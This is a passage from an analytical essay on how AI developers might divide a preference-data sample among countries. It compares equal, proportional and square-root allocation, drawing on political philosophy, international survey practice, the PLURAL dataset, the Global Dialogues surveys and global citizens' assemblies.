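A developer sampling people's views must choose between describing each country and describing humanity as a whole. If a model will adapt its advice to the user's country, the developer needs a usable estimate for every country. A country's population barely affects the precision of its estimate, so every country, whatever its size, needs enough participants, recruited to reflect the people who live there.

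The sample should be divided differently if its purpose is to set a single default answer for the whole world. Wu and Bodhwani write a population's distribution of opinion as the sum of its groups' distributions, each weighted by the group's share of the population. In the four-country world, a 50-point error in the estimate for D shifts the world figure by only 0.05 points, while a 5-point error in the estimate for A shifts it by 4.5. Someone who wants only the world figure should therefore draw most of the sample from A.

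Researchers have more often wanted separate figures for countries or smaller groups than one figure for a whole population. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the model's aim and the people it was meant to match. Some papers had several combinations of the two, so there were 38 in total. The model was meant to match countries or regions in 17 of these, smaller groups in 14, and an undivided population in 7. An undivided population can be the residents of one country rather than the whole world.

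Some developers mainly want a model that works acceptably for every group of users. They collect opinion data to reduce the model's error for each group, so they need to track that error. If people in D like much the same answers as people in A, the model may already serve them well, and more participants from D would add little. If the model misjudges what people in C want, developers may need hundreds of participants from there. They cannot learn this from population figures, so they have to test the model first.

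Political philosophy offers some support for putting the worst-served group first. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks what principles people would choose for AI behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they might want the technology to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. But the least well off are not always the people a model serves worst. A poor English speaker may get much better answers than a rich speaker of a language with few speakers.

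### Equal persons or equal peoples

If annotators are to have authority, the developer must decide what to treat as equals. Gabriel asks whether individuals or states should be represented in decisions about AI and leaves the question open.

The argument for representing individuals is that one person, one vote expresses people's equality. Majority voting also lets more people live under rules they have endorsed. If a developer draws 2,000 people from the four countries in proportion to population, everyone has a 1 in 500,000 chance of selection. If the developer draws 500 from each country, the chance is 1 in 2,000 for a resident of D and 1 in 1.8 million for a resident of A. It is hard to see how the developer could justify this 900-fold difference to a resident of A.

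The main reply is that people in A could outvote everyone else on every question. Majority rule is easier to accept for people who win some votes and lose others. Abizadeh (2021) argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that political equality sometimes requires formally unequal arrangements such as federalism, because members of a persistent minority lack the power that comes with numbers. This argument justifies extra places in the sample for groups that keep losing, but not for every small country. If D's residents usually agree with A's, they win most votes without extra places, while a religious minority within A may lose for decades.

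The best-known argument for treating peoples as equals comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, a "people" in this theory shares a government, common sympathies and a conception of justice. Rawls imagines representatives of peoples agreeing on rules for international relations without knowing how large their own people's population or territory is. The representatives start as equals and have no reason to introduce inequalities. None would accept a rule that sacrificed their people's basic interests to raise the world's total welfare. Those interests include the people's self-respect, which rests on its history and culture. The United Nations General Assembly applies a similar idea to states, giving India and Fiji one vote each.

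Critics ask why Rawls puts representatives of peoples, rather than individuals, behind the veil of ignorance. An individual who didn't know which of the four countries they lived in would have a 90% chance of living in A, and little reason to give D an equal say. Rawls also doesn't count every existing state as a people. The peoples in his theory want above all to run their own affairs, which is a much better reason to let D's residents shape the answers given in D than to give them a quarter of the votes on a model that everyone uses.

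National control also has limits. Gabriel argues that we should seek principles with wider support because some practices that a society endorses are oppressive, models that follow different national moralities could reproduce conflict between countries, and advanced AI may be hard to divide along borders.

The European Parliament is a compromise between equality of states and equality of people. Under the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, each member state gets between 6 and 96 seats, and large states have more inhabitants per seat. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the treaty in 2009. On the figures before the court, a German member would represent about 857,000 people and a Maltese member about 67,000, so a Maltese vote would weigh roughly twelve times as much as a German one. The court held that "one man, one vote" applies only within a single people, whereas the parliament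 represents several.

One argument for the minimum number of seats also applies to samples. According to the judgment, the small states believed that strictly equal votes might leave them with a single member, who could not reflect the balance between a country's political camps. Similarly, one participant from D cannot show that people in D disagree.

The court's reasoning is hard to apply to an AI company, though. The court accepted unequal votes because the member states had given the Union limited powers by treaty and remained in charge. It would have objected if the parliament had held the powers of a national one, since a majority of members could represent a minority of citizens. No people has given an AI company powers by treaty. Giving each person equal weight therefore seems the better starting point for rules that apply to all users, and the claims of peoples are strongest for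 answers given within their own countries.

Neither rule prevents a majority from supporting something harmful. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, notes that corporal punishment of children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so counting states instead of persons would probably not help. The paper concludes that some commitments, such as refusing to endorse domestic violence, should not depend on public preferences at all. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence for alignment but not as its final standard. These arguments count against giving a sample unlimited authority, but a developer can still measure how many people support corporal punishment without building a model that recommends it.

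The people in a carefully chosen sample may also have little control over the AI system. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control should extend beyond supplying data to the system's objectives and design. If a company picks the prompts, writes the candidate answers and decides how to use the annotators' choices, the annotators control very little, however fairly the company divides places in the sample among countries.

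### Which population has the claim

Dividing a sample in proportion to population requires first specifying which population. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the question of standing and argues that designers cannot leave it to the people they consult. Even a vote on who may vote requires an earlier decision about who takes part. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, men voted to give women the vote.

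Current users are an obvious choice, because the developer already knows something about them and the model's answers affect them. Choosing them can greatly change an allocation. Suppose 10% of people in A use AI and 80% do in the other three countries. If the developer allocates by number of users, A's places fall from 1,800 to about 1,060, and B's rise from 180 to about 850. People whom existing models serve badly also have less reason to become users, so a sample of users may leave out the people whom the models serve worst.

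AI systems also affect people who don't use them. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving habits from its occupants, who may prefer to travel fast even though the extra pollution harms people outside the car. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the democratic idea that the public should have input into decisions that affect it, and mentions AI's influence on loans and university admissions.

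Political philosophers call the question of who should have a say in a decision the boundary problem. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024) sets out three common answers. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision affects, the all-subjected principle to everyone subject to it, and the affinity principle to people with national, social or cultural ties. The all-subjected principle hardly applies to a chatbot's tone, but it comes much closer to applying to a model that decides on loans.

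The all-affected principle is the most inclusive of the three and the hardest to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy objects that the principle sets no clear limit on who counts as affected. A poor person in South Asia is arguably affected when someone elsewhere buys a chocolate bar, because the money could have gone to that poor person instead. Having a say also doesn't always require a vote, since a country that suffers from its neighbour's pollution can negotiate over it.

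A sample can represent all people or only adults. Baum wrote in 2017 that about a quarter of humanity was under 15. Leaving children out may do little harm if their parents take part, but it shifts places away from countries where children are a larger share of the population. If places are allocated by adult population, a country where half the residents are adults gets 50 places for every 80 given to an equally populous country where four-fifths are. A developer can avoid this by allocating places by total population and filling them with adults, who then also represent the children. Future generations are a harder problem because nobody can recruit them, and only rules set outside the sample can protect them.

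Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that who takes part in a decision cannot be settled separately from where it applies and which issues it covers. The population a developer should sample can therefore change with the question. Hindi speakers who use a model are the right people to ask whether its Hindi sounds polite. If the question is how far the model may help a government monitor citizens, the people it could be used against have a claim to be asked, even if they never use a chatbot. All adults are a more defensible population than current users for rules of that kind.

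Once the developer has fixed the purpose and the population, the allocation has something definite to optimise.

| Purpose | What the allocation should aim for |
|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | The closest agreement with the designers' own decisions |
| Learn facts, including unfamiliar harms | The widest range of relevant knowledge and experience |
| Describe each country | The smallest margin of error in the least precisely measured country |
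| Describe humanity as a whole | The smallest margin of error for the population-weighted average |
| Serve every group of users acceptably | The smallest model error for the worst-served group |
| Give persons equal authority | The same chance of selection for every person |
| Give peoples equal authority | The same number of places for every people |

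## The same number of people from every country

Sampling the same number of people from every country suits a developer who wants to describe each country or give each an equal say in what a model does. Survey researchers have done roughly this for decades, mostly because a country's population barely affects how many interviews are needed to describe it.

### Why national samples are so similar

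The World Values Survey and its European counterpart, the European Values Study, coordinate their surveys and publish a joint dataset. EVS/WVS (2021), which describes the dataset, gives the targets for the wave that began in 2017. Countries with more than 2 million people had to reach an effective sample size of 1,200, and smaller countries 1,000. The World Values Survey required at least 1,500 in very large and diverse countries such as India and China. India's minimum was one and a half times Andorra's, although India has about 18,000 times as many people.

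The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people, 2.8 for 1,200 and 2.5 for 1,500. A thousand interviews in Andorra reach about one resident in 80. The same rate in India would take about 18 million interviews and bring the margin down to 0.02 points, far more precision than anyone needs. The mathematics doesn't justify the lower target for small countries, because even in Andorra the correction for population size shrinks the margin by less than 1%. The lower target is probably a concession to small research budgets.

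Afrobarometer (2023), a network that surveys Africans about democracy and quality of life, describes a national sample of 1,200 people as a widely accepted balance between precision and cost. Doubling the sample to 2,400 would only reduce the margin of error from 2.8 percentage points to 2.0, but it would give more information about groups within the country. According to IHSN, an international catalogue of survey data, Afrobarometer planned 2,400 interviews each in South Africa and Nigeria for its third round because it considered these societies extremely heterogeneous.

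Most of these surveys set their targets as effective sample sizes, so a country that clusters its interviews in a few neighbourhoods needs more interviews. The European Social Survey (2024) plans to do the same in its twelfth round, with an effective 1,600 people per country, or 860 where fewer than 2 million are eligible. Kaminska and Lynn, in *Survey-Based Cross-Country Comparisons Where Countries Vary in Sample Design* (2017), argue that a common effective size is the more sensible standard for a survey that has many questions and no single most important statistic. If there were one, each country could have whatever sample that statistic required.

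Real samples are less equal than the targets. The European Values Study's *EVS 2017* page reports that some countries planned for fewer respondents than the minimum. WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* reports 2,306 respondents in the World Values Survey's current wave. Funding explains some of the differences in sample size. Under the European Values Study's *Cooperation agreement* (2023) with the World Values Survey, European teams negotiate their sample size according to local conditions such as funding. The Policy Institute at King's and its partners obtained a £1 million grant for the 2026 British survey, but researchers in many countries have no comparable funder.

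The *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), a survey of attitudes to AI commissioned by the United Nations Development Programme, came much closer to strict equality. Its methodology lists between 1,000 and 1,034 respondents in each of 21 countries, including 1,002 in Comoros, which has fewer than a million people, and 1,008 in China, which has 1.4 billion. Most respondents answered by telephone.

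### Four countries with 500 participants each

In the four-country example, equal allocation gives every country 500 participants and the same margin of error. The last column shows the weight each response needs for a world average to count countries in proportion to their populations.

| Country | Participants | Margin of error | A resident's chance of selection | Weight in a world average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
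| A | 500 | 4.4 points | 1 in 1,800,000 | 3.6 |
| B | 500 | 4.4 points | 1 in 180,000 | 0.36 |
| C | 500 | 4.4 points | 1 in 18,000 | 0.036 |
| D | 500 | 4.4 points | 1 in 2,000 | 0.004 |

If opinion is equally divided in every country, splitting the 2,000 people equally among the countries keeps the largest margin of error as small as possible. Equal samples also give the most precise comparison between two countries. The difference between two countries' results has a margin of error of 0.98 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. This is 6.2 percentage points with 500 people in each country, and 10.3 points with 900 in one and 100 in the other.

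The weights exactly correct for D's residents being 900 times as likely to be selected as A's, but they also make the world average less precise. When every country has m participants, the effective sample size for a world average is m divided by the sum of the squared population shares. Here that sum is 0.9² + 0.09² + 0.009² + 0.001², or about 0.818, and 500/0.818 is about 611. The developer has paid for 2,000 participants but gets the precision of 611. A accounts for 99% of the variance of the world average, so extra participants in B, C or D would barely help.

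Real populations are less lopsided, but the loss is still large. India and China have about 18% and 17% of the world's people, and the squares of these two shares alone add up to 0.061. A survey of 1,000 people in each of 190 countries, or 190,000 people in total, would therefore have an effective size of at most about 16,000 for estimating a world average.

### PLURAL: 100 people from each of 20 countries

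The most direct use of equal allocation in alignment data is *PLURAL*, which researchers at Cornell University published in July 2026. Its first release uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, taken from the joint European and World Values Survey data, which cover 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. The researchers chose five countries for their experiments (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe) and drew the other 15 at random, each time from whichever cultural group on the Inglehart–Welzel map had the fewest countries so far. The random draw selected Iceland, North Macedonia, China and the United States, among others.

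The researchers divided each country's respondents into 24 strata by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, and drew from each stratum in proportion to its share of the population. They used simulations to choose a sample size of 100 people per country. For each country and each possible sample size, they drew 10,000 samples and measured how far the mix of strata was from the national mix. With 100 people, at least 99% of the samples in every country could have matched the national mix by moving no more than 5% of the sample to other strata.

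This test shows that a sample of 100 people can match the population on sex, age and education, but not that it matches the population's opinions. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of 9.8 points, and matching on these three characteristics reduces it only as far as they predict people's answers.

The researchers then turned the questionnaire answers into preference data. They kept only questions about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether family should come before leisure. They dropped questions about facts and personal practice, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. This left 41 of 59 groups of questions. For each respondent and each group, a language model received the person's demographic profile, the questions and the answers. It then wrote five requests for advice, each with one answer the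 person would presumably prefer and one they would reject. A second step expanded these answers to the length of a normal chatbot reply. The researchers divided the work at random among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 so that no single model's tendencies would dominate.

In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer advises against joining and suggests official channels. *PLURAL* puts the total at about 500,000 comparisons, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five comparisons per group multiply to 410,000. By either count, each respondent accounts for more than 200 comparisons, and the data for India still reflect the views of 100 Indians.

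### Did the national differences survive?

To check whether the generated text preserved differences between countries, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess which of the five test countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time when given the original survey answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. When given a numerical summary of the difference between each person's preferred and rejected answers, it was right 78.0% of the time, so most of the information about nationality remained. Some of that information may come from local details that the language models added, but subtracting one answer from the other should remove much of their effect.

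Generation also preserved the diversity within countries. The researchers measured how far apart the respondents in a country were from one another, before and after generation, and the two distributions differed by only about 5% of the average distance. They also read 50 comparisons themselves and found 98% of them faithful to the survey answers. They noticed a few oddities, including a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

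For the training test, the researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, for each of the five countries. They compared the models' advice with national scores from GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers that rates 62 societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and avoidance of uncertainty. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, GPT-5 Mini rated the answers from 1 to 7, and the error was the average distance from the country's scores. Training reduced the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). These reductions are relative to the untrained model, although the abstract describes the 27.7% as a gain over "strong baselines". Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

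Grounding the data in real survey answers seems to matter. About 5,000 *PLURAL* comparisons reduced the error for India by 18.1%, while the same number produced by the same procedure from invented Indian personas instead of real respondents reduced it by 7.0%.

Still, the five trained models resembled each other much more than the five countries do. On the GLOBE scales, two countries were 0.494 points apart on average, while two models were only 0.089 apart, about 18% as far. The error for India fell from 1.304 to 0.943, so the Indian model must have moved at least 0.36 points. Since the trained models ended up so close together, most of that movement was probably common to all five. Even after training, the Indian model was further from India's scores than India typically is from the other countries. Training on the preferred answers without the rejected ones kept up to 30% of the distance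 between countries, so the choice of training method causes part of the problem.

The researchers also recruited 176 people through Prolific to compare answers from different models and say which was more typical of values in their country. Against the untrained model, the *PLURAL* version won 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. Against a model trained on Meta's Community Alignment data, it won 62% of the time in India but only 52% in Brazil. The researchers had picked the 36 prompts on which the models' automatic scores differed most, so the gap would be harder to notice in ordinary use. The evaluators weren't representative of their countries, since 52 of the 68 Indians were under 30 and 53 were men. Prolific had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the test there.

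### What machine-written English can represent

*PLURAL*'s main advantage over most preference data is that its respondents come from national samples rather than a website's pool of volunteers. If a respondent said that children should learn obedience, the comparisons can apply that view to a realistic question about a teenager's curfew. The researchers did not filter out views they might dislike, so if a respondent found bribery justifiable or thought that men have more right to a job than women, the preferred answers support that position.

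Every prompt and answer is in English. The researchers chose this to separate values from differences in language, but it means the data contain nothing about what sounds polite in Japanese or preachy in Portuguese. A Malaysian who favours obedience might still dislike a long English-style essay defending it, and the researchers didn't ask about this. The instructions also told the language models to take sides and argue strongly, so a respondent who gave a lukewarm answer on the questionnaire can end up with a forceful one. The comparisons also can't cover topics that the survey left out.

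The original interviews also limit who can be in the sample. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* page lists Hindi as the only interview language in India, so the 100 Indians presumably include nobody who speaks only Tamil or Bengali. Matching the sample by education cannot add these people.

### Borders and missing countries

Under equal allocation, a region's influence depends on how many countries it contains. Suppose A splits into ten countries of 90 million people each. The world now has 13 countries, and each gets about 154 of the 2,000 participants. The people of the former A go from 500 places to about 1,540, although their number and opinions haven't changed.

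The joint dataset also covers six countries that once belonged to Yugoslavia, with fewer than 20 million people between them. If the Cornell researchers extended *PLURAL* to all 92 countries and territories with 100 people each, the former Yugoslavia would get 600 places and India 100. The dataset lists Northern Ireland separately from Great Britain, and Hong Kong and Macau separately from mainland China. Whoever drew up the list may have had good practical reasons, but under a strictly equal rule each of these entries gets as many places as India.

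The European Values Study supplied 38% of the respondents in the joint dataset (59,438 of 156,658), from 36 countries with about 9% of the world's people. According to IHSN's note on an earlier collection of World Values Survey data, without weights the Nordic and Baltic countries would count for more than India, China, the United States and Russia combined.

Sampling the same number of people from every country can work against a developer who wants to reduce the Western lean. Seven of *PLURAL*'s 20 countries are Western (the United States, Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Sweden, Iceland and Portugal), and they supply 35% of the respondents but have about 6% of the world's people. The Cornell researchers trained a separate model for each country, so the imbalance didn't affect their results. A developer who trained one model on the whole dataset, counting every comparison once, would give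 these seven countries nearly six times the weight that their share of the world's population would give them.

In practice, "the same number from every country" covers only countries where somebody has already paid for a survey or can recruit participants. The joint dataset includes only four countries south of the Sahara: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. It is missing South Africa, Saudi Arabia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million people.

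### Weighting the answers afterwards

Survey researchers usually respond to the complaint that equal samples overcount small countries by weighting the answers by population afterwards. Carey explains in *Countries and Citizens* that analysts need population weights when they combine or group countries, but not when they compare them one by one. Kaminska and Lynn recommend scaling the weights routinely, so that each country's weights add up to its population.

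Leslie Kish, the statistician behind the formula for effective sample size, suspected that analysts give every country equal weight because it looks like common sense, seldom after much thought (*Cumulating/Combining population surveys*, 1999). He believed that equal weights can often cause serious bias, but warned that weighting samples of roughly equal size in proportion to population can greatly increase the variance. Analysts therefore have to balance bias against variance.

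The four-country example shows why the weighted average is better despite its wider margin of error. Suppose 40% of people in A and 60% in the other three countries want a model to give blunt answers. The true world figure is 42%. An unweighted average of the 2,000 participants would be about 55%, with a margin of only 2.2 points, and would wrongly indicate that a majority wants blunt answers. The weighted average has a margin of 4.0 points but is centred on 42%.

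If A and the rest of the world agreed perfectly, the unweighted average would be better, since it would be more precise and have no bias. With 2,000 participants and opinion near 50%, weighting gives a smaller typical error once A differs from the rest by more than about 2.6 percentage points. With only 100 participants, the threshold would be about 12 points, because random error is much larger in a sample that small. Countries often differ by more than 2.6 points on questions about values, so a developer with a large sample should nearly always weight when estimating a world average. Weights can also be used when training a model, where they have other side effects.

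Kish was less sure what to do about China and India. Under equal weights they count for too little, and under population weights an "Asian average" is mostly an average of the two. In his 1999 paper, he suggested leaving both out of Asia and reporting them separately, as if each were a continent. That works for a table of results, but not for a developer who needs one default answer for all users, including the third of humanity who live in those two countries.

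Kish suggests grouping similar countries and using those with respondents to represent those without. The results are accurate only to the extent that people in the grouped countries think alike. Zimbabwe is the only sub-Saharan African country in the first release of *PLURAL*, so with this method the answers of 100 Zimbabweans would represent more than a billion people.

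## In proportion to population, and the square-root compromise

Unlike equal allocation, which treats countries as equals, proportional allocation treats people as equals. It measures average world opinion most precisely, but it leaves small countries with hardly any participants. Survey statisticians have developed several compromises, of which the square-root rule is the simplest.

### The same chance for every person

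If a country has N₁ of the world's N people, its number of participants in a sample of n is

n₁ = n × N₁/N.

In the four-country example, proportional allocation gives A 1,800 of the 2,000 places, B 180, C 18 and D 2. Dividing both sides of the formula by N₁ gives a resident's chance of selection, n₁/N₁ = n/N. Since n/N is the same for every country, all residents have the same chance.

Proportional allocation also makes weights unnecessary, since every response would get a weight of 1. An analyst can take a plain average of all 2,000 answers, as long as people in every country are equally willing to respond. The effective sample size is the full 2,000.

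Dividing a sample in proportion to population gives the smallest margin of error for the world average if opinion varies equally within every country. Adding a participant in a country reduces the variance of that average by an amount that depends on the country's population share divided by its number of participants. Proportional allocation makes this ratio the same everywhere, so moving a participant from one country to another wouldn't reduce the variance further.

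A developer could also draw 2,000 names from a single list of all one billion people. Everyone would again have the same chance, but the number from each country would be left to luck, and about one sample in seven would include nobody from D. The political scientist James Fishkin organised a Europe-wide citizens' forum that sampled each country separately. In *Representing the whole EU*, he argues that this guarantees small countries a place and can also reduce sampling error. The gain in precision is usually small. If 40% of people in A and 60% elsewhere want blunt answers, fixing the number of people drawn from each country reduces the variance of the estimated world average by only 1.5%.

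D's two places are also the fewest that a survey of separate areas would normally allow. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* gives two people per area as a natural minimum. Two people can disagree, but if 70% of D's residents hold one view, two randomly chosen residents have a 58% chance of agreeing, including a 9% chance that both hold the minority view.

### A thousand places in the real world

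The world has about 8.3 billion people. The table divides 1,000 places in proportion to population, using the 2026 figures in Worldometer's *Most populous countries*, which are based on United Nations projections.

| Country | Population | Share of the world | Places in 1,000 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 million | 17.8% | 178 | 7.3 points |
| China | 1,413 million | 17.0% | 170 | 7.5 points |
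| United States | 349 million | 4.2% | 42 | 15 points |
| Ethiopia | 139 million | 1.7% | 17 | 24 points |
| A country of 5 million | 5 million | 0.06% | 0.6 | none |

The ten most populous countries get 566 of the 1,000 places, but even a country in this group can be poorly measured. Ethiopia, the tenth most populous, gets 17 places, which is too few to learn much about its people. A country of five million people, about the population of New Zealand, would need a world sample of roughly 1,660 to get one place and 166,000 to get 100.

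Any country with fewer than about 8.3 million people is due less than one place in a sample of 1,000. Rounding down would exclude its residents, and rounding up would give them more than their share. A lottery avoids both problems. A country due 0.6 places gets one with a probability of 60%, so its residents have the same chance of selection as everyone else. The developer can also combine small neighbouring countries into one stratum and draw people at random from the whole group. Neither method produces a usable estimate for each small country, but both keep the estimate of the world average unbiased.

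### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs surveys called Global Dialogues, which ask about 1,000 people per round what they think of AI. Its participants come from Prolific, a website that PRISM also used. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), Prolific's case study of the project, describes quotas for regions rather than countries. Each region gets places in proportion to its population, so if Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's people, it gets 8.5% of the sample.

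In regions where Prolific has many members, it also sets quotas by country and sex. In regions where participants are harder to find, places go to people from any country, first come, first served, so the mix of countries depends on where Prolific has members. When a region fills slowly, Prolific's staff reopen studies and message people, but they also "redistribute remaining spaces", which can move places away from the regions that are hardest to reach.

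Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, checked the outcome for seven rounds. Hadfield writes from the Collective Intelligence Project itself, which makes the fairly poor scores more credible. The index compares the sample's shares, p, with the population's shares, q, across all groups:

index = 1 − ½ × Σ|p − q|.

A score of 1 means a perfect match. A score of 0.6 means that 40% of the participants would have to be swapped for people from other groups.

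Global Dialogues averaged 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continents, 0.76 for world regions and 0.60 for countries. To match the world's population, about 17% of participants would have had to come from a different continent, and 40% from a different country. For comparison, a sample that was proportional except for leaving out China would need about 17% of its participants replaced. With every country split into urban and rural areas, Global Dialogues averaged 0.42, while a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could score 0.95. The small sample is therefore not the main reason for the low scores.

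Much of the problem is that rural people rarely take part. Scores for the urban-rural split alone were between 0.62 and 0.64, a mismatch of about 37 percentage points. About 55% of the world's people lived in urban areas in 2018, the year of Hadfield's benchmark, so roughly nine in ten participants must have been urban.

Weights can correct such imbalances, but they greatly reduce the effective sample size. When Hadfield weighted by country, gender and age together, the average round of 1,075 people had an effective size of 189. The uneven weights alone would reduce it to about 350, and a correction for incomplete coverage reduces it further, to 189. Weighting only by country would cause a smaller reduction.

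Banks calls the sample "genuinely globally representative". The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) describes Global Dialogues as the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI. The second claim has some support because the sample matches the world's mix of countries, genders and ages better than the World Values Survey does, with a score of 0.34 against 0.20. But the World Values Survey draws random samples within countries, and its average effective size on the same measure is about 5,700, while Global Dialogues recruits volunteers from an online panel. As Hadfield acknowledges, a sample with a perfect score can still be biased if the people recruited in each group differ from the rest of that group.

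The project reports six dialogues in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries, but the seven rounds in Hadfield's paper add up to about 7,500 people. The three rounds with an exact country count covered 57, 63 and 65 countries. The project's larger figures may include other work or combine countries from several rounds, so they are a poor guide to any one sample.

### Two assemblies chosen by lottery

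Organisers of global citizens' assemblies have tried to follow the proportional rule with far fewer people. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery spend weeks learning about an issue and agreeing on recommendations. The first global assembly, in 2021, brought together 100 people to discuss climate change.

*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the Global Assembly, for which an algorithm drew 100 points on a map. It favored places where more people live but limited how many points a populous country could get. The points fell in 49 countries. China and India got 18 each and the United States got 5, all close to their shares of the world's population. Singapore and the Palestinian Territories got one each, about 14 times their share.

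These places would score about 0.77 for countries on Hadfield's measure, a much better match than Global Dialogues achieved with ten times as many people. Much of the remaining mismatch is unavoidable, because with only 100 places, a country with 0.2% of the world's population gets either none or five times its share.

Selection was largely random only up to the choice of points on the map. A local organisation near each point then recruited four to six candidates, and a second lottery chose one of them. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and candidates, but some recruiters turned to friends, relatives of acquaintances or people they had worked with. The pandemic had made door-to-door recruitment impossible in many places, and some recruiters thought it dangerous to approach strangers. A person with no link to such an organisation had little chance of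 selection, even if their country had the right number of places.

The organisers called the assembly "a snapshot of the human family". It came within five percentage points of all its published targets for gender, age and education. It also aimed for 33% of members to answer "no" when asked whether climate change is a global crisis, and 32% did. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. The assembly had matched the world's answers to the question without including the view that the question was supposed to detect. De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, in *The Global Climate Assembly*, point out that "global" and "crisis" can be translated and understood in several ways, so a "no" was not necessarily a sign of scepticism.

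The 2026 Global Citizens' Assembly, on food and climate, had 105 members. Strict proportionality would have given India about 19 and China about 18. According to the Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, everyone had a "near-equal" chance of selection, subject to maximum quotas for countries and UN regions, a minimum of 60 countries, and slightly better odds in the countries most vulnerable to climate change. The better odds respond to a weakness of the first assembly, whose lottery missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands.

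Each of these rules moves the assembly away from proportional allocation. The 2021 lottery reached only 49 countries, so a minimum of 60 countries probably took places from large ones. The caps could have a larger effect than the minimum, but the organisers' description doesn't give them. A cap of ten, for example, would cut an Indian's chance of selection by almost half.

The assembly met its target for countries. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) reports members from more than 60 countries and territories. It describes the selection as mirroring the world's population "with a slight favour to the Global South", but a sample that favours some countries can't fully mirror the population. Favouring vulnerable countries may well be right for an assembly on food and climate, but it is a reason to call the assembly diverse rather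 than representative of the world's population.

### Counting users instead of residents

A company may prefer to allocate places by the number of people who use AI in each country. Every user then has the same chance of selection, but people who don't use AI can't be selected.

Sampling people in proportion to their use of AI can be reasonable when the question is about the product itself. People who use a chatbot every day can say whether its answers are too long, and a company loses little by not asking people who have never seen one. But this rule favors people who already have access to AI, which depends on income, internet connections, language and where companies choose to operate. The data also give the developer no reason to improve the models for people who don't use them because they work badly for them.

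The result also depends on whose users the company counts. If its chatbot isn't available in China, a sample of its own users will include almost nobody there, whereas a sample of all AI users would give China many places because many people there use Chinese models. Either allocation goes out of date quickly. In the earlier example, where 10% of people in A and 80% elsewhere use AI, a rise to 40% in A would increase its places from about 1,060 to 1,640 of the 2,000. Preference data collected today may train models that people use for years, so a forecast of future users would be a better basis than a count of present ones.

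Hadfield's index can't determine which population to use. It normally counts every person equally, but a developer can choose any benchmark. If the developer uses the number of users, a sample that leaves out everyone without internet access can get a perfect score.

### Between proportional and equal

Equal, square-root and proportional allocation all use the same formula. Each country's number of places is proportional to its population raised to a power q, which a developer can set anywhere from 0 to 1. Setting q to 1 gives proportional allocation. Setting q to 0 gives every country the same number of places, because any population raised to the power 0 is 1. Square-root allocation is the midpoint, with q = ½.

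The square roots of the four populations, in millions, are 30, 9.49, 3 and 1, which add up to 43.49. Dividing the 2,000 places by this total gives 46 for each unit of square root, so A gets 1,380, B gets 436, C gets 138 and D gets 46. The table compares the three rules, with margins of error in brackets.

| | Equal (q = 0) | Square-root (q = ½) | Proportional (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 (4.4 points) | 1,380 (2.6) | 1,800 (2.3) |
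| B | 500 (4.4) | 436 (4.7) | 180 (7.3) |
| C | 500 (4.4) | 138 (8.3) | 18 (23) |
| D | 500 (4.4) | 46 (14) | 2 (69) |
| World: effective sample size | 611 (4.0) | 1,650 (2.4) | 2,000 (2.2) |
| A D resident's chance of selection, relative to an A resident's | 900 times | 30 times | the same |

The formula is only a rough guide for C's 18 people and doesn't apply to D's two, who are too few to estimate opinion from. The square-root rule samples 420 fewer people from A than the proportional rule does, which hardly affects A's margin. It samples more than twice as many people from B and nearly eight times as many from C, while the world margin rises by only 0.2 points. D's estimate improves too, but its margin of 14 points is still too wide for most purposes.

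India has about 295 times as many people as a country of five million. The square-root rule reduces this ratio to 17 to 1 in the sample. If every country took part in a survey of 1,000 people, India would get roughly 45 places and the smaller country about three. No choice of q can produce good national estimates with an average of only about five participants per country.

### Where the power rule comes from

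National statistical offices have long faced a similar problem, because they need figures for both the whole country and provinces of very different sizes. Molefe (2022) traces power allocation to a 1988 paper by Michael Bankier. Bankier's full rule also gives more places to areas where answers vary more relative to their average. If this relative variation is the same everywhere, the allocation depends only on population.

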